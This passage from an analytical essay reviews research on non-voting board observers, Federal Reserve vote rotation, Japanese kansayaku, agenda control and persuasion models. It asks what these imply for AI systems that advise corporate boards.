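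In the years that followed, companies with activist observers became less profitable. They were also less likely to find a buyer and more likely to go into liquidation or leave the stock exchange. Lee and Muthyala accept that observers may not have caused the fall in profitability. It is also unclear whether a vote would have helped much. *Does Adding an Activist to the Board Improve Shareholder Returns?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that companies that gave activists full board seats in a settlement trailed the S&P index by 6.5% over three years, while those that added only independent directors trailed it by 7.8%. The activists usually held only one or two seats.

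The two share-price studies may not conflict, because prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 with no new appointment, $102 with an observer and $106 with an additional director. If nobody expects an appointment, news of an observer raises the price from $100 to $102. Now suppose that an activist has arrived, and that investors see a 70% chance of a directorship and a 30% chance of an observer. The shares already trade at

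0.7 × $106 + 0.3 × $102 = $104.80

News of an observer now lowers the price to $102, a fall of 2.7%, even though the observer adds the same $2 to the value of a share. This fits Lee and Muthyala's interpretation that investors take an observer's seat as a sign that the activist will have limited influence.

An appointment can also reveal bad news about the company. *Blockholder Representation on the Board* (Krüger, Limbach and Voss) models a large shareholder who takes a board seat. In the model, other investors treat this as a sign of trouble and the share price falls, even though the seat commits the shareholder to stay invested and monitor the managers, which improves performance. A fall in the share price therefore doesn't show that the new board member is useless or harmful.

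Both studies of observers measure the forecasts of investors outside the boardroom. Together they suggest that investors expect observers to be of some use, but expect less from an activist's observer than from an activist with a directorship. Neither study measures whether observers change what boards decide.

### Directors who mainly advise

*Advisory Directors* (2011), by Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defines an advisory director as an independent director who sits on none of the board's main monitoring committees. If the company has any advisory committees, the director must also sit on at least one of them.

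Faleye and colleagues argue that advisory directors give better advice for two reasons. They spend less time checking on management, so they have more time for strategy. The chief executive is also more likely to trust them, and so to share information and bring them ideas early. A chief executive is less likely to mention a plan that is going wrong to a director who may later have to cut the chief executive's pay.

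But these directors also vote. If companies with more of them did better, the reason might be their advice, their votes, or the chief executive's knowledge that they had votes. The research is more useful for deciding whether one person should both advise and monitor.

The argument about trust applies to some AI systems, such as Aiden Insight, which IHC assigned both strategic planning and the monitoring of ethics and compliance. Managers who know this may be more careful about what they tell it. Aiden depends less on their trust than a human adviser does because it can draw on the financial data of IHC's subsidiaries either way, but that data will not include a manager's private doubts about a project.

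### What carries over to an AI adviser

The popularity of human observers is weak evidence of demand for AI ones. Investors like the role largely because it spares them a director's liability, which software does not have. Human observers also often represent someone with power over the company, such as a lender who can call in a loan or an investor who can refuse to join the next funding round. An AI system lacks this source of influence, so its advice has to convince directors on its merits unless a powerful person backs it. For example, a junior executive may find it awkward to contradict a system that the chief executive has installed and praised in public.

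The working methods of human observers carry over to an AI adviser much better. An observer who sends the chief executive questions before a meeting can change a few slides, while an AI system that prepares the board papers can affect all the papers and also answer each director's questions in private. Human observers have to limit how much they say because they take speaking time from directors, but seven directors can each spend an hour with the same AI system the evening before a meeting without using any of the board's time. The seating rules and etiquette that limit a human observer's share of the discussion don't limit these private conversations.

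An AI adviser may also have access to more information than a human observer. Companies often withhold legal advice and trade secrets from human observers, particularly when the observer's employer is a potential competitor. A company that regards an AI system as its own tool has less reason to withhold them. The worry about Microsoft's observer then shifts to whether the system's supplier can see the company's data. IHC addresses this by running Aiden on its own premises, as Packin and Alon-Beck mention in a footnote.

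The fear that an observer's role will be symbolic applies at least as strongly to AI. A company can announce an AI observer for publicity and then ignore it, and outsiders would struggle to tell. But the company could test whether the system's analysis affects decisions by withholding it on randomly chosen items. This is harder with a person, because it would be awkward to ask an investor's observer to stay away, and directors would still know the observer's views from earlier conversations.

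## What a vote adds to a seat at the table

Companies choose whether to appoint an observer or a director, so any comparison of the two partly reflects their reasons for choosing. The US Federal Reserve allows a better comparison because the presidents of its regional banks gain and lose votes on interest rates by a fixed rotation, but attend and speak at meetings whether or not they have a vote.

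### Rotating votes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks, which influences borrowing costs across the economy. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, the committee has twelve voting members: the seven governors, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who serve one-year terms. The seven presidents without a vote receive the same staff forecasts and join the discussion.

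A 1942 law fixed the order in which Federal Reserve bank presidents vote on interest rates. Chicago and Cleveland alternate years, and nine other banks each vote one year in three. Inflation in a district therefore doesn't affect when its president votes, so researchers can compare the same presidents with and without a vote.

Fos and Xu (2025), in *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, used the rotation to study 472 meetings from 1969 to 2019. They identified meetings in which economic conditions in the voting presidents' districts affected the interest rate, while conditions in the other districts had no detectable effect. Their basic calculation splits inflation into two averages:

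change in rate = a + b × inflation in voting districts + c × inflation in non-voting districts + d × previous rate

Fos and Xu found that b, the coefficient for the five voting districts, was positive. They could not distinguish c, the coefficient for the seven nonvoting districts, from zero. If the committee gave every district equal weight, c would be larger than b because it covers more districts.

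One version of *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?* counts 130 such meetings, based on three criteria: the federal funds rate was a relevant policy tool, inflation differed substantially between districts, and the committee's decision was unanimous. The first criterion excludes the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when the rate was close to zero and could hardly fall further.

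The July 2024 draft of *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives an effect size for a larger group of 206 meetings, which had to meet only the first two criteria. A one-standard-deviation rise in voting districts' inflation predicted an increase of 12.7 basis points (0.127 percentage points) in the federal funds rate, about half of a quarter-point rise. New York always votes, which could have distorted the result, but the effect shrank by only about a fifth when Fos and Xu left it out.

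The claim has narrowed from draft to draft. In December 2023 Fos and Xu reported the effect across all 472 meetings. By July 2024 it appeared only where inflation differed widely between districts, and they added the unanimity criterion later still. It makes sense to exclude meetings where the rate could not move or where every district needed the same rate, since a vote could hardly matter there. The unanimity criterion is harder to defend, because unanimity is partly a result of the bargaining that Fos and Xu want to study. Selecting meetings by it could create or exaggerate a pattern.

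To check whether chance could explain the July 2024 result, Fos and Xu repeated the calculation with 5,000 random voting schedules. Only about 3% produced an effect for voting districts as statistically strong as the one from the real schedule. This is reassuring, but the check doesn't account for how the meetings were chosen. Researchers who try several subsets of meetings are more likely to find a strong result by chance.

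National inflation and the staff's forecasts had no significant effect in the 130 meetings, which is also odd, because a committee responsible for the whole country presumably did not ignore both. Inflation in voting districts, in non-voting districts and in the country as a whole tends to move together, and 130 meetings may be too few to separate their effects. For the same reason, the insignificant result for non-voting districts does not prove that their presidents had no influence.

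The calculation detects only whether a president pulls the interest rate towards what would suit conditions in their own district. It would miss the influence of a non-voting president who persuaded the committee with a better account of the national economy.

### How one vote in twelve can matter

One vote in twelve rarely decides the outcome on a committee that is usually close to unanimous, and voting presidents dissent only 8% of the time. If having a vote gives presidents more influence over the interest rate, it must do so mostly before the vote is taken, while the chair is looking for a proposal that the voting members will accept. At that stage, a president can use the possibility of a public dissent to bargain.

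Fos and Xu found some evidence of this. Voting presidents were more likely to dissent when their district's inflation was high. A rise of one standard deviation in inflation added between 2 and 2.8 percentage points to the 8%. They also searched transcripts from 1976 to 2017 for names associated with each district, such as its universities, large companies and newspapers. Participants mentioned a district about 20% more when its president had a vote, and the governors alone mentioned it 51% more. Governors can serve for up to 14 years, so many of the same people were shifting their attention as the votes rotated.

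This may also explain why the effect appears in unanimous meetings. If the chair concedes enough to a voting president to prevent a dissent, that president's district affects the rate and the record shows no disagreement. A dissent may mean that the two did not reach such a compromise.

Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, found a much smaller difference between voters and non-voters. Their research assistants read the records of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and noted the interest rate that each participant wanted. Howes and colleagues then calculated how closely the committee's decision followed each person's preference:

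| Role | Pass-through of preference into decision |
| --- | --- |
| Chair | 0.82 |
| Governor | 0.42 |
| Regional president with a vote | 0.39 |
| Regional president without a vote | 0.34 |

A pass-through of 0.39 means that when a president wanted a rise one percentage point larger, the committee's rise was 0.39 points larger on average. Like an agreement rate, this figure can be high for someone with no influence. The gap in pass-through between presidents with and without a vote is more informative because the vote rotates among them. That gap is only 0.05 and is not statistically significant.

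The two findings are compatible if a vote matters a lot when districts have conflicting interests and very little otherwise. A result by Coughlan, cited in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions* (Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser, 2022), gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It concerns committees whose members each hold some private information. If the members want similar things and can talk before they vote, they can all share what they know and then vote the same way. It then makes no difference which of them has a vote, as long as everyone takes part in the discussion.

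The chair's pass-through is more than twice that of a voting president, although each has one vote. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), by the same economists, reports that the chair's view typically prevails when disagreements remain unresolved. The chair's extra influence must come from the position and the authority that others grant it.

Members who vote against the chair also seem to lose influence. After a single dissent, the pass-through of a member's preferences in later meetings fell by roughly 20% to 30%, even after Howes and colleagues allowed for how extreme the member's views were. They suggest that the committee may punish dissenters to keep its members together. They also suggest that members may dissent once they have already lost the argument, in which case dissent reflects declining influence rather than causing it.

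### Voters press their case harder

Someone who loses the right to vote might try to make up for it by talking more. Ehrmann and colleagues call this the loss-compensation hypothesis. Their rival hypothesis is that having a vote motivates people to prepare and argue, because their effort is more likely to affect the decision.

Ehrmann and colleagues tested the two on transcripts of 160 FOMC meetings and around 2,800 speeches from 1994 to 2013. A regional president is supposed to bring local knowledge to the committee, and answers to a board of directors with strong local ties. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each president responded to the gap between district and national unemployment, both in the number and tone of speeches between meetings and in the length and tone of remarks during them.

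The evidence mostly supported the motivation hypothesis. Presidents gave more weight to regional conditions in years when they had a vote. In a VoxEU column, Ehrmann and colleagues add that the difference was larger after a meeting with dissenting votes, when the committee was divided and a vote presumably mattered more.

Fos and Xu's result is hard to attribute to the vote alone, because a president who gets a vote also argues harder for the district, and the governors give the district more attention. The rotation shows the combined effect on the interest rate, and nobody has measured how much of it would remain if voting presidents argued no harder than before.

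Not all the evidence suggests that non-voters go quiet. Ehrmann and colleagues mention research by Ellen Meade, who found that non-voting presidents voiced more disagreement than voting presidents did with the interest rate proposed by Alan Greenspan, then the chair. Like a board observer, a non-voting president may be freer to object but easier to ignore, because the president's objection does not threaten a unanimous decision. More open disagreement would also lower non-voters' pass-through in a calculation like that of Howes and colleagues, because people who state their disagreements look further from the final decision than people who keep quiet.

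Regional bank presidents without a vote may also compensate through lending. Each regional bank lends to commercial banks through a facility called the discount window. Fos, Tamburelli and Xu (2025), in *Local Monetary Policy*, found that this lending declined when a district had high inflation or low unemployment but its president had no vote. This suggests that regional banks without a say in the national rate tighten credit locally instead. If so, taking away a person's vote has less effect when they control something else that serves the same purpose.

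Financial markets responded more to speeches by presidents without a vote, which seems to contradict all this. Ehrmann and colleagues measured the response by the size of the daily change in yields (interest rates) on US government debt. In years when a president had a vote, the response to a speech was smaller by 26% of the average daily change for three-month debt and by 11% for five-year debt.

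Their explanation is that voters talk more about their own regions, while investors in government debt care about the whole country and so find more useful information in a non-voter's speech. The gap was widest for speeches where voters concentrated most on regional conditions. For three-month debt, it reached 35% before the Federal Reserve published its regular report on the districts, and 40% after meetings with a dissent.

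A market reaction to a speech shows that investors learned something, not that the speaker influenced the committee. Suppose the chair already plans to raise rates, and a non-voting president gives a speech accurately describing the strength of the national economy. Investors now expect a rise and yields go up, but the committee does what it would have done anyway. A voting president could give a speech about local factories that barely moves the market, then get the committee to raise rates by less at the meeting.

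### Japan's kansayaku

Japanese companies have a much older non-voting role with strong legal powers, the *kansayaku*, or audit and supervisory board member. A kansayaku must attend every board meeting but is not a director and has no vote. Kanda (2024), in *Japan's Audit & Supervisory Board Member System*, explains that shareholders elect kansayaku for four-year terms, twice as long as directors' terms. A large public company must have at least three kansayaku, including at least one who works full-time, and at least half must come from outside the company.

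Kansayaku can inspect the company's operations and assets at any time, and can object at board meetings to resolutions that are illegal or seriously inappropriate. If a director's unlawful act might cause the company considerable damage, a kansayaku has the right to ask the director to stop. Kansayaku also decide whether the company sues its own directors. In return, they owe the company a duty of care and may have to pay damages if they breach it.

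These powers mainly concern legality. Lawyers generally understand that the role does not include judging whether a lawful decision is wise, although kansayaku must check that directors have taken proper care. A kansayaku can therefore do more than a director to resist an illegal transaction, but has no comparable power over a lawful acquisition that seems overpriced.

Since the early 2000s, Japanese companies have been able to replace kansayaku with committees of directors, who do vote. Comparing the companies that switched with those that didn't doesn't by itself show what the vote adds, because the companies chose whether to switch, and those that did may already have differed in profitability, ownership or plans for reform. For example, a company that switched because its foreign shareholders wanted it to might have improved under pressure from those shareholders even if it had kept its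 kansayaku.

The switch also changes several things at once. Under the system introduced in 2014, a committee with a majority of outside directors takes over the audit. It also reviews whether decisions are appropriate, and none of its members has to work full-time. A kansayaku can act alone, whereas the new committee generally acts as a body. The board may also delegate more decisions to individual directors under certain conditions. Even if a government assigned companies to the two systems at random, a difference in their results would show the effect of all these changes together, not of the vote alone.

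### When power weakens advice

More power can also make a person's advice less effective. Doron Levit's *Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (2020) models a principal who has information that an agent lacks. The principal can advise the agent and, if the agent ignores the advice, can intervene at a cost. Levit finds that the power to intervene limits how much the principal can influence the agent through communication.

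A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A deal would earn a manager $3 million, but it would also cost the manager and an investor either $1 million each or $10 million each, with equal probability. The investor knows which amount it would be and advises against the deal in both cases.

If the investor can only advise, the manager's expected result from going ahead is

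3 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = −$2.5 million

so the manager follows the advice. Now suppose the investor can also stop the deal, at a cost of $4 million. The investor will do this to avoid losing $10 million but not to avoid losing $1 million. The manager's expected result from ignoring the advice becomes

0.5 × (3 − 1) + 0.5 × 0 = $1 million

The manager now goes ahead, because the investor will step in if the deal is really bad. The investor used to lose nothing and now loses an average of 0.5 × $1 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $2.5 million.

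The Federal Reserve evidence suggests the opposite, since governors paid more attention to districts with a vote. But the situations differ. A voting president can cause problems for the chair's proposal but cannot save the committee from a mistake, so nobody can safely ignore the president's warnings and count on the vote to prevent one. Levit's result applies more to a power to overrule than to one vote among many.

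The problem in the example could arise with an AI adviser whose objection triggers a costly human review. Managers might start to ignore its milder warnings because they assume a review will catch the serious problems. But if the system can block a deal automatically and at no cost, as VITAL apparently could, the problem disappears because the system would stop both kinds of bad deal.

### What an AI adviser lacks without a vote

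An adviser without a vote most clearly lacks bargaining power. Nobody has to change a proposal to win over Aiden Insight, and its disagreement cannot prevent a unanimous decision. A negative vote from SKAI could at least embarrass a chair who wanted unanimity. An adviser without a vote also cannot block a proposal when the directors are split closely enough for one vote to matter, unless the company has separately given it that power.

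Both losses matter most when the adviser represents an interest that the directors do not share, as a regional president may when speaking for a district. An AI system has no district, but its supplier or the executive who configured it may have interests that affect its recommendations. Without a vote, the system cannot be used to bargain for those interests. They can affect the decision only if the directors find its advice persuasive or other people act on it.

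The motive to engage matters less with an AI adviser, because software does not lose motivation. A human adviser without a vote may put in less effort, which further limits that person's influence, but this extra limit does not apply to an AI. Directors may still listen less to a system whose support they do not need, as the governors apparently did with non-voting presidents.

Regional presidents keep their local knowledge when they lose their votes, and they receive the same staff forecasts as everyone else, so a vote gives them no extra information. The rotation therefore measures the value of a vote among people who all have access to the same papers. An AI system that prepares those papers is more like the Federal Reserve's staff, who write the forecasts and set out policy options labelled A, B and C for the committee to discuss. The staff never vote, so the rotation cannot measure their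 influence.

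## Choosing the questions and the options

The Federal Reserve's staff set out several policy options before each vote, but company boards usually get only one. For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the minutes of 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies, covering one year per company between 2007 and 2009. The state owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two. The minutes record what each person said. The boards had more than one option to choose from in only 1% of their decisions.

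The chief executives of these companies had no vote, because Israeli law barred them from serving as directors, but they attended virtually every meeting and made most of the proposals. Boards voted against the chief executive in 0.9% of decisions and accepted only part of the proposal in another 1.5%, which together make 2.5% (the figures are rounded). The abstract of the 2011 working paper gives 3.3%, but in the body of the paper this is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The abstract of the 2013 journal version by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach gives 2.5%.

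Some important matters never came to a vote. One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. Its chief executive kept the directors informed about the negotiations, chose the new partner, and announced the choice as an update. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. Discussions of strategy made up 1% of what the boards dealt with.

The directors still asked for more information on 8% of items and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. Some initiatives were small, such as changing a few details of a lease. In a larger one, a director persuaded a board that had to approve a policy on company cars to look into the subject properly. The board spent two meetings comparing the policy with other companies' and then wrote a new one. At 63% of meetings, the board took an initiative, asked for information or departed from the chief executive's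 proposal at least once.

The 63% looks hard to square with the 2.5%, but it counts meetings, and the average meeting covered about six items. Boards did at least one of these things on 19.2% of items. If those items had been scattered at random, they would have touched

1 − (1 − 0.192)^6.1 = 73%

of meetings. Requests for information also leave a proposal as it was unless the answer changes someone's mind. The initiatives are a better guide to how often directors reshaped what they were given, which was about one item in twelve.

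### Why directors rarely say no

A board may reject few proposals because the chief executive dominates it, or because the chief executive avoids proposing anything it might refuse. Suppose a chief executive has 100 ideas and the board would reject 30 of them. If the chief executive foresees 28 of the rejections and drops those ideas, the board votes on 72 proposals and rejects two, or 2.8%. The minutes record only those two rejections, even though the board's preferences stopped all 30 ideas.

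Judging by the minutes, much of the disagreement was settled before the vote. Directors often argued during the discussion, but those in the minority then voted with the majority. Each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a vote against the chief executive's proposal by about 20%. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach suggest that chief executives may find it harder to get a large board to agree beforehand. The minutes do not cover those earlier conversations, so they do not show whether the chief executive was persuading the directors or adjusting the proposal to suit them.

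At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's budget was much too large. One board demanded a new budget with large cuts, and got it. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The board then approved the original budget, and the study codes this second case as agreement.

The figures also don't show that the proposals were good. Boards turned down only 1% of proposals on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. The business proposals may have been better, but Aghion and Tirole's model also predicts this pattern when directors know too little to judge. Chief executives were not solely responsible for the lack of options. Directors who asked for alternatives usually wanted a clear recommendation along with them. One board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions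 that would have very different effects on the company's financial reports. It refused at first, told the parties to agree among themselves, and chose only after several months.

Shareholder votes offer firmer evidence that proposers have an advantage. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), a study of online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, reviews research showing that management's proposals pass at very high rates and that management wins a disproportionate share of close votes. Good proposals could explain the high pass rates, but they do not easily explain the close votes. If quality were the only cause, narrow defeats should be about as common as narrow wins. Managers can probably influence a vote that is going badly, for example by lobbying large shareholders.

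The Israeli sample is small, and its directors had unusually little at stake. Ministers appointed them, and most received a fixed fee of between $185 and $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what a proposer gains by offering voters a single option. One example is Oregon, where school districts had to put larger budgets to a local referendum. If voters reject the proposal, spending falls back to a level already set by law. In the model, the proposer wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

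The same reasoning applies to a board. Suppose seven directors would ideally spend 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 million on a project, so the median director wants 50 million. Spending is now 20 million and will stay there if the proposal fails. Each director votes for whichever amount is closer to their own ideal, and votes yes if the two are equally close. The proposer wants 100 million.

A proposal of 100 fails. The halfway point between 20 and 100 is 60, so only the two directors who want at least 60 support it. A proposal of 80 has its halfway point at 50. The four directors who want 50 or more vote for it, and it passes by four votes to three. At 81, the median director switches to no. The highest amount that can pass is therefore

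2 × median − status quo = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80

The median director has the deciding vote but gains nothing, because 80 is as far from 50 as 20 was. The proposer gets three quarters of the increase it wanted without needing a vote of its own.

The proposer's power depends on how bad the alternative is. If rejection would leave the project with no money, 100 would pass. If spending were already 40, the most that could pass would be 60, and if it were 50 or more, no increase could pass. The chief executive who spoke of a vote of no confidence also made rejection worse, since the directors risked a leadership crisis as well as a dispute over money. An adviser who describes what will happen if the board does nothing can have a similar effect. If spending would really stay at 40 but the directors believe it would fall to 20, they will accept 80.

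All of this holds only if nobody else can make a proposal. If any director may propose an amendment, someone can suggest 50 in place of 80. The six directors who want 60 or less all prefer 50, including three who would have voted for 80 over 20. No later amendment can defeat 50, because four directors want 50 or less and would oppose any increase, and four want 50 or more and would oppose any cut. Spending therefore ends at 50, regardless of what the proposer wanted or what the status quo was.

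Most boards can amend proposals, but this limits a proposer's power less in practice than in theory. To propose a budget of 50 instead of 80, somebody has to know what 50 would pay for, and the board papers may contain costings only for 80. Amendments are also awkward when directors vote without meeting in person, as Samruk-Kazyna's usually do.

AI could weaken or strengthen the proposer's power. A director who can ask a system for a costed version at 50 the evening before the meeting is much more likely to get an amendment passed. But AI can also help the proposer find out what the directors will accept. Birchall reports that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. A proposer who knows only that the median director wants between 40 and 60 can safely propose no more than 2 × 40 − 20 = 60. If the rehearsals show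 that the median director wants 50, the proposer can ask for 80.

### The order of the questions

An agenda can determine the outcome even when it leaves no option out. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine describe a flying club they belonged to, whose members had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but the members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine arranged the agenda as a series of questions, and the club chose the fleet they wanted.

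One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under a different agenda, so they tested the idea with committees in a laboratory. They concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

An invented example shows how the order of questions can matter. Seven directors must choose between expanding into Germany, expanding into France, and paying down debt. Their preferences are:

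| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Germany | Debt | France |
| Two | France | Debt | Germany |
| Two | Debt | Germany | France |

Suppose the chair first asks whether to expand abroad. The five directors whose first choice is a foreign country vote yes, and Germany then beats France by five votes to two. If the chair instead starts by asking which country would be better, Germany again beats France by five to two but then loses to paying down debt by four to three.

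The first agenda leads to Germany only if directors vote for their favourites without thinking ahead. The two who prefer France could work out that expansion will mean Germany, their last choice, and use the first vote to support paying down debt instead. Working this out is easy with three options but much harder with a few hundred possible fleets of aircraft.

An AI system that plans agendas can affect decisions in this way without an aim of its own. It has to decide what counts as a question for the board and put the questions in some order, which may favour one result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for instance by turning a person's need into a predicted cost. If an agenda planner ranked items by their financial exposure, a safety complaint whose cost nobody had estimated might come last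 in a long meeting, or not come up.

### When an AI system draws up the list

An AI agent that helps plan agendas, as the one at Lloyds reportedly does, could also draft proposals or cut a long list of acquisition targets to three. It has agenda power only if directors adopt its list without adding to it. If they add whatever they like, its list is just a first proposal.

The best measurement of how strongly a list draws people to the options on it comes from medicine. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each case had 14 to 16 possible treatments, which a panel of experts had rated in advance. Some physicians saw two or three "options to consider" chosen by an AI model.

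Physicians chose one of the model's listed treatments in 38.5% of decisions when they saw the list, compared with 15.6% without AI. The list therefore shifted about 27% of the decisions that would otherwise have gone elsewhere (22.9 out of 84.4). Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference between good lists and poor ones. Leaving out a treatment can also affect what physicians choose. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid, and when it wrongly included good ones, physicians chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

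Even so, physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose a treatment that wasn't on it more than 60% of the time. They were specialists who knew the other treatments and could choose any of them. A list could restrict company directors more, because directors who receive three acquisition targets may never have heard of a fourth.

Another group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment. They chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same drug with a different amount of fluid, and this was often better. Those who saw the options to consider chose an optimal treatment in 47.9% of decisions, almost the same as physicians without AI. The difference between 47.9% and 56.3% could be due to chance. Offering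 one option is therefore not always more restrictive than offering several. The physicians could adjust the recommendation, just as directors with the right to amend could replace 80 with 50.

### Whether AI narrows the choice

By default, language models tend to produce lists with little variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that models' product ideas were better than people's on average but clustered in parts of the range of possible solutions. Levina (2026) describes thousands of simulations in which leading models almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the company's situation, a pattern she and her colleagues call "trendslop". A shortlist might therefore contain four versions of one popular idea and leave out a dull option, such as closing a division.

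These results concern what models produce, and people may add options of their own. Whether they do seems to depend on how they use the model. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers composed metaphors with different kinds of AI help. Those who received ideas from a model produced a less varied collection than the others. The collection stayed varied when the writers supplied the ideas and the model only polished the wording. A board that outlines a proposal and has AI draft it therefore has less reason to worry about narrowing its options than one that asks AI what to propose.

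When people start using the AI may also matter. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three arguments of their own first. Those who started alone ended up with more arguments, and their arguments were less like the model's. The procedure may explain part of this, because the second group already had three arguments before the model could add any.

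The clearest evidence that AI can widen the range of options comes from *Too Late to Prune*, in which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 three-person teams to design a product. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 for review. Teams that had a language model during the search entered the selection stage with about 20 distinct ideas, compared with about 4 for teams without AI. The teams with AI cut these to fewer than three proposals on average, and expert raters scored their results 0.83 standard deviations higher than those of teams without AI.

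Other teams received the same model for the same length of time, but only during the selection stage. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in quality. Huang and colleagues explain that teams keep late ideas without comparing them with the others because they would rather spend the time finishing their work. The model also replied only to the member who had asked, and some late ideas entered the final submission without appearing in the team's chat.

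Early access did not narrow the teams' choice the way the studies of individual writers would suggest. One reason may be that the teams had to discard most of their ideas, which made them compare the model's suggestions with their own. But most of the 16 extra ideas probably came from the model. If so, the teams had more to choose from but were mostly choosing among its suggestions. A board in that position could reject nine of a system's ten options and still choose one of the system's.

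Training a system on a company's own history might not help. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that personalising AI agents that choose on people's behalf kept people's choices more distinct from one another's but narrowed the range of what each person chose. SKAI, with its archive of board documents, could similarly suggest options that suit Samruk-Kazyna's past better than its present.

A different problem arises when the same model both writes proposals and selects them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models favoured CVs written by language models over CVs written by people. In simulations covering 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. If managers draft investment proposals with the model that also screens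 them for the board, a proposal that someone wrote unaided could drop out before any director sees it, and the board's minutes would not record a rejection.

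## Selecting and summarising the information

A proposal that reaches the directors comes with facts that somebody has chosen, ordered and worded. *Framing* means using those choices to influence a decision. It doesn't change the options or require false statements. For example, a paper on an acquisition can accurately report the target's sales growth on page one and the loss of its largest customer on page 140.

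### Persuasion without a false statement

A board that remembers its adviser favours a particular result is still less protected than it might expect, as *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed. The paper's example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The example also fits an adviser that gains from every acquisition and a board that wants only good ones.

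Suppose 30% of proposed acquisitions are good and 70% are bad. The board approves an acquisition if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without any further information, the board rejects them all, because each has only a 30% chance of being good. If the adviser revealed which acquisitions were good, the board would approve only those, which are 30% of the total.

The adviser instead designs a screening test that passes every good deal and three sevenths of the bad ones, and recommends whatever passes. It therefore recommends

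0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 60%

of deals. Half of these are good, which just meets the board's standard, so the board approves them all. It does so even though it knows the test's pass rates, knows why the adviser chose them, and knows that only 30% of deals are good. The adviser has reported every result truthfully.

The board gains nothing from this advice. It approves the 30% of deals that are good and rejects another 40% that are bad, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as if it had no adviser and rejected every deal. Yet the adviser has changed the outcome of 60% of decisions without having a vote.

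A stricter board reduces the number of bad deals the adviser can get approved. If a share p of deals is good and the board requires a probability of at least t that a deal is good, the adviser can win approval for at most p/t of all deals. When 30% of deals are good and the board requires 75%, the limit is 0.3/0.75 = 40%, and a quarter of the approved deals are bad.

The result depends on what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption. The adviser chooses the test before it knows the results, the board can see which test it chose, and the adviser cannot distort or conceal what the test finds. Otherwise the adviser would have an incentive to pass the remaining bad deals too, and a board that expected this would stop treating a pass as evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, as when American prosecutors hold evidence favourable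 to the accused, or where researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients.

They also prove that the adviser could not gain more from any other form of communication, so 60% is the maximum, but only for boards that draw the right inferences. Directors who wrongly believed that the test passed only good deals would approve everything that passed, even if the adviser passed every deal.

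Software meets part of the commitment assumption better than a person does, because a fixed program applies the same test to every deal, even when the result is inconvenient for its supplier. The test may be an ordinary setting, such as how much debt a company can have before the program marks it as risky. But directors are unlikely to know how many bad deals that setting lets through, and the supplier may be able to change it between meetings.

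### When the board discounts the advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser that can, without penalty, say anything to a listener who cannot check it, which economists call *cheap talk*. They found that a biased adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* sets out a simple version in which the adviser always wants slightly more than the listener does.

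A board might have to decide how much to spend on a project. The right budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, and only the adviser knows it. The board knows that the adviser wants to spend $10 million more than the right amount, a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the adviser named an exact figure, the board would subtract $10 million, so the adviser would have a reason to add $20 million, which the board would then subtract. As these adjustments continued, the board would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

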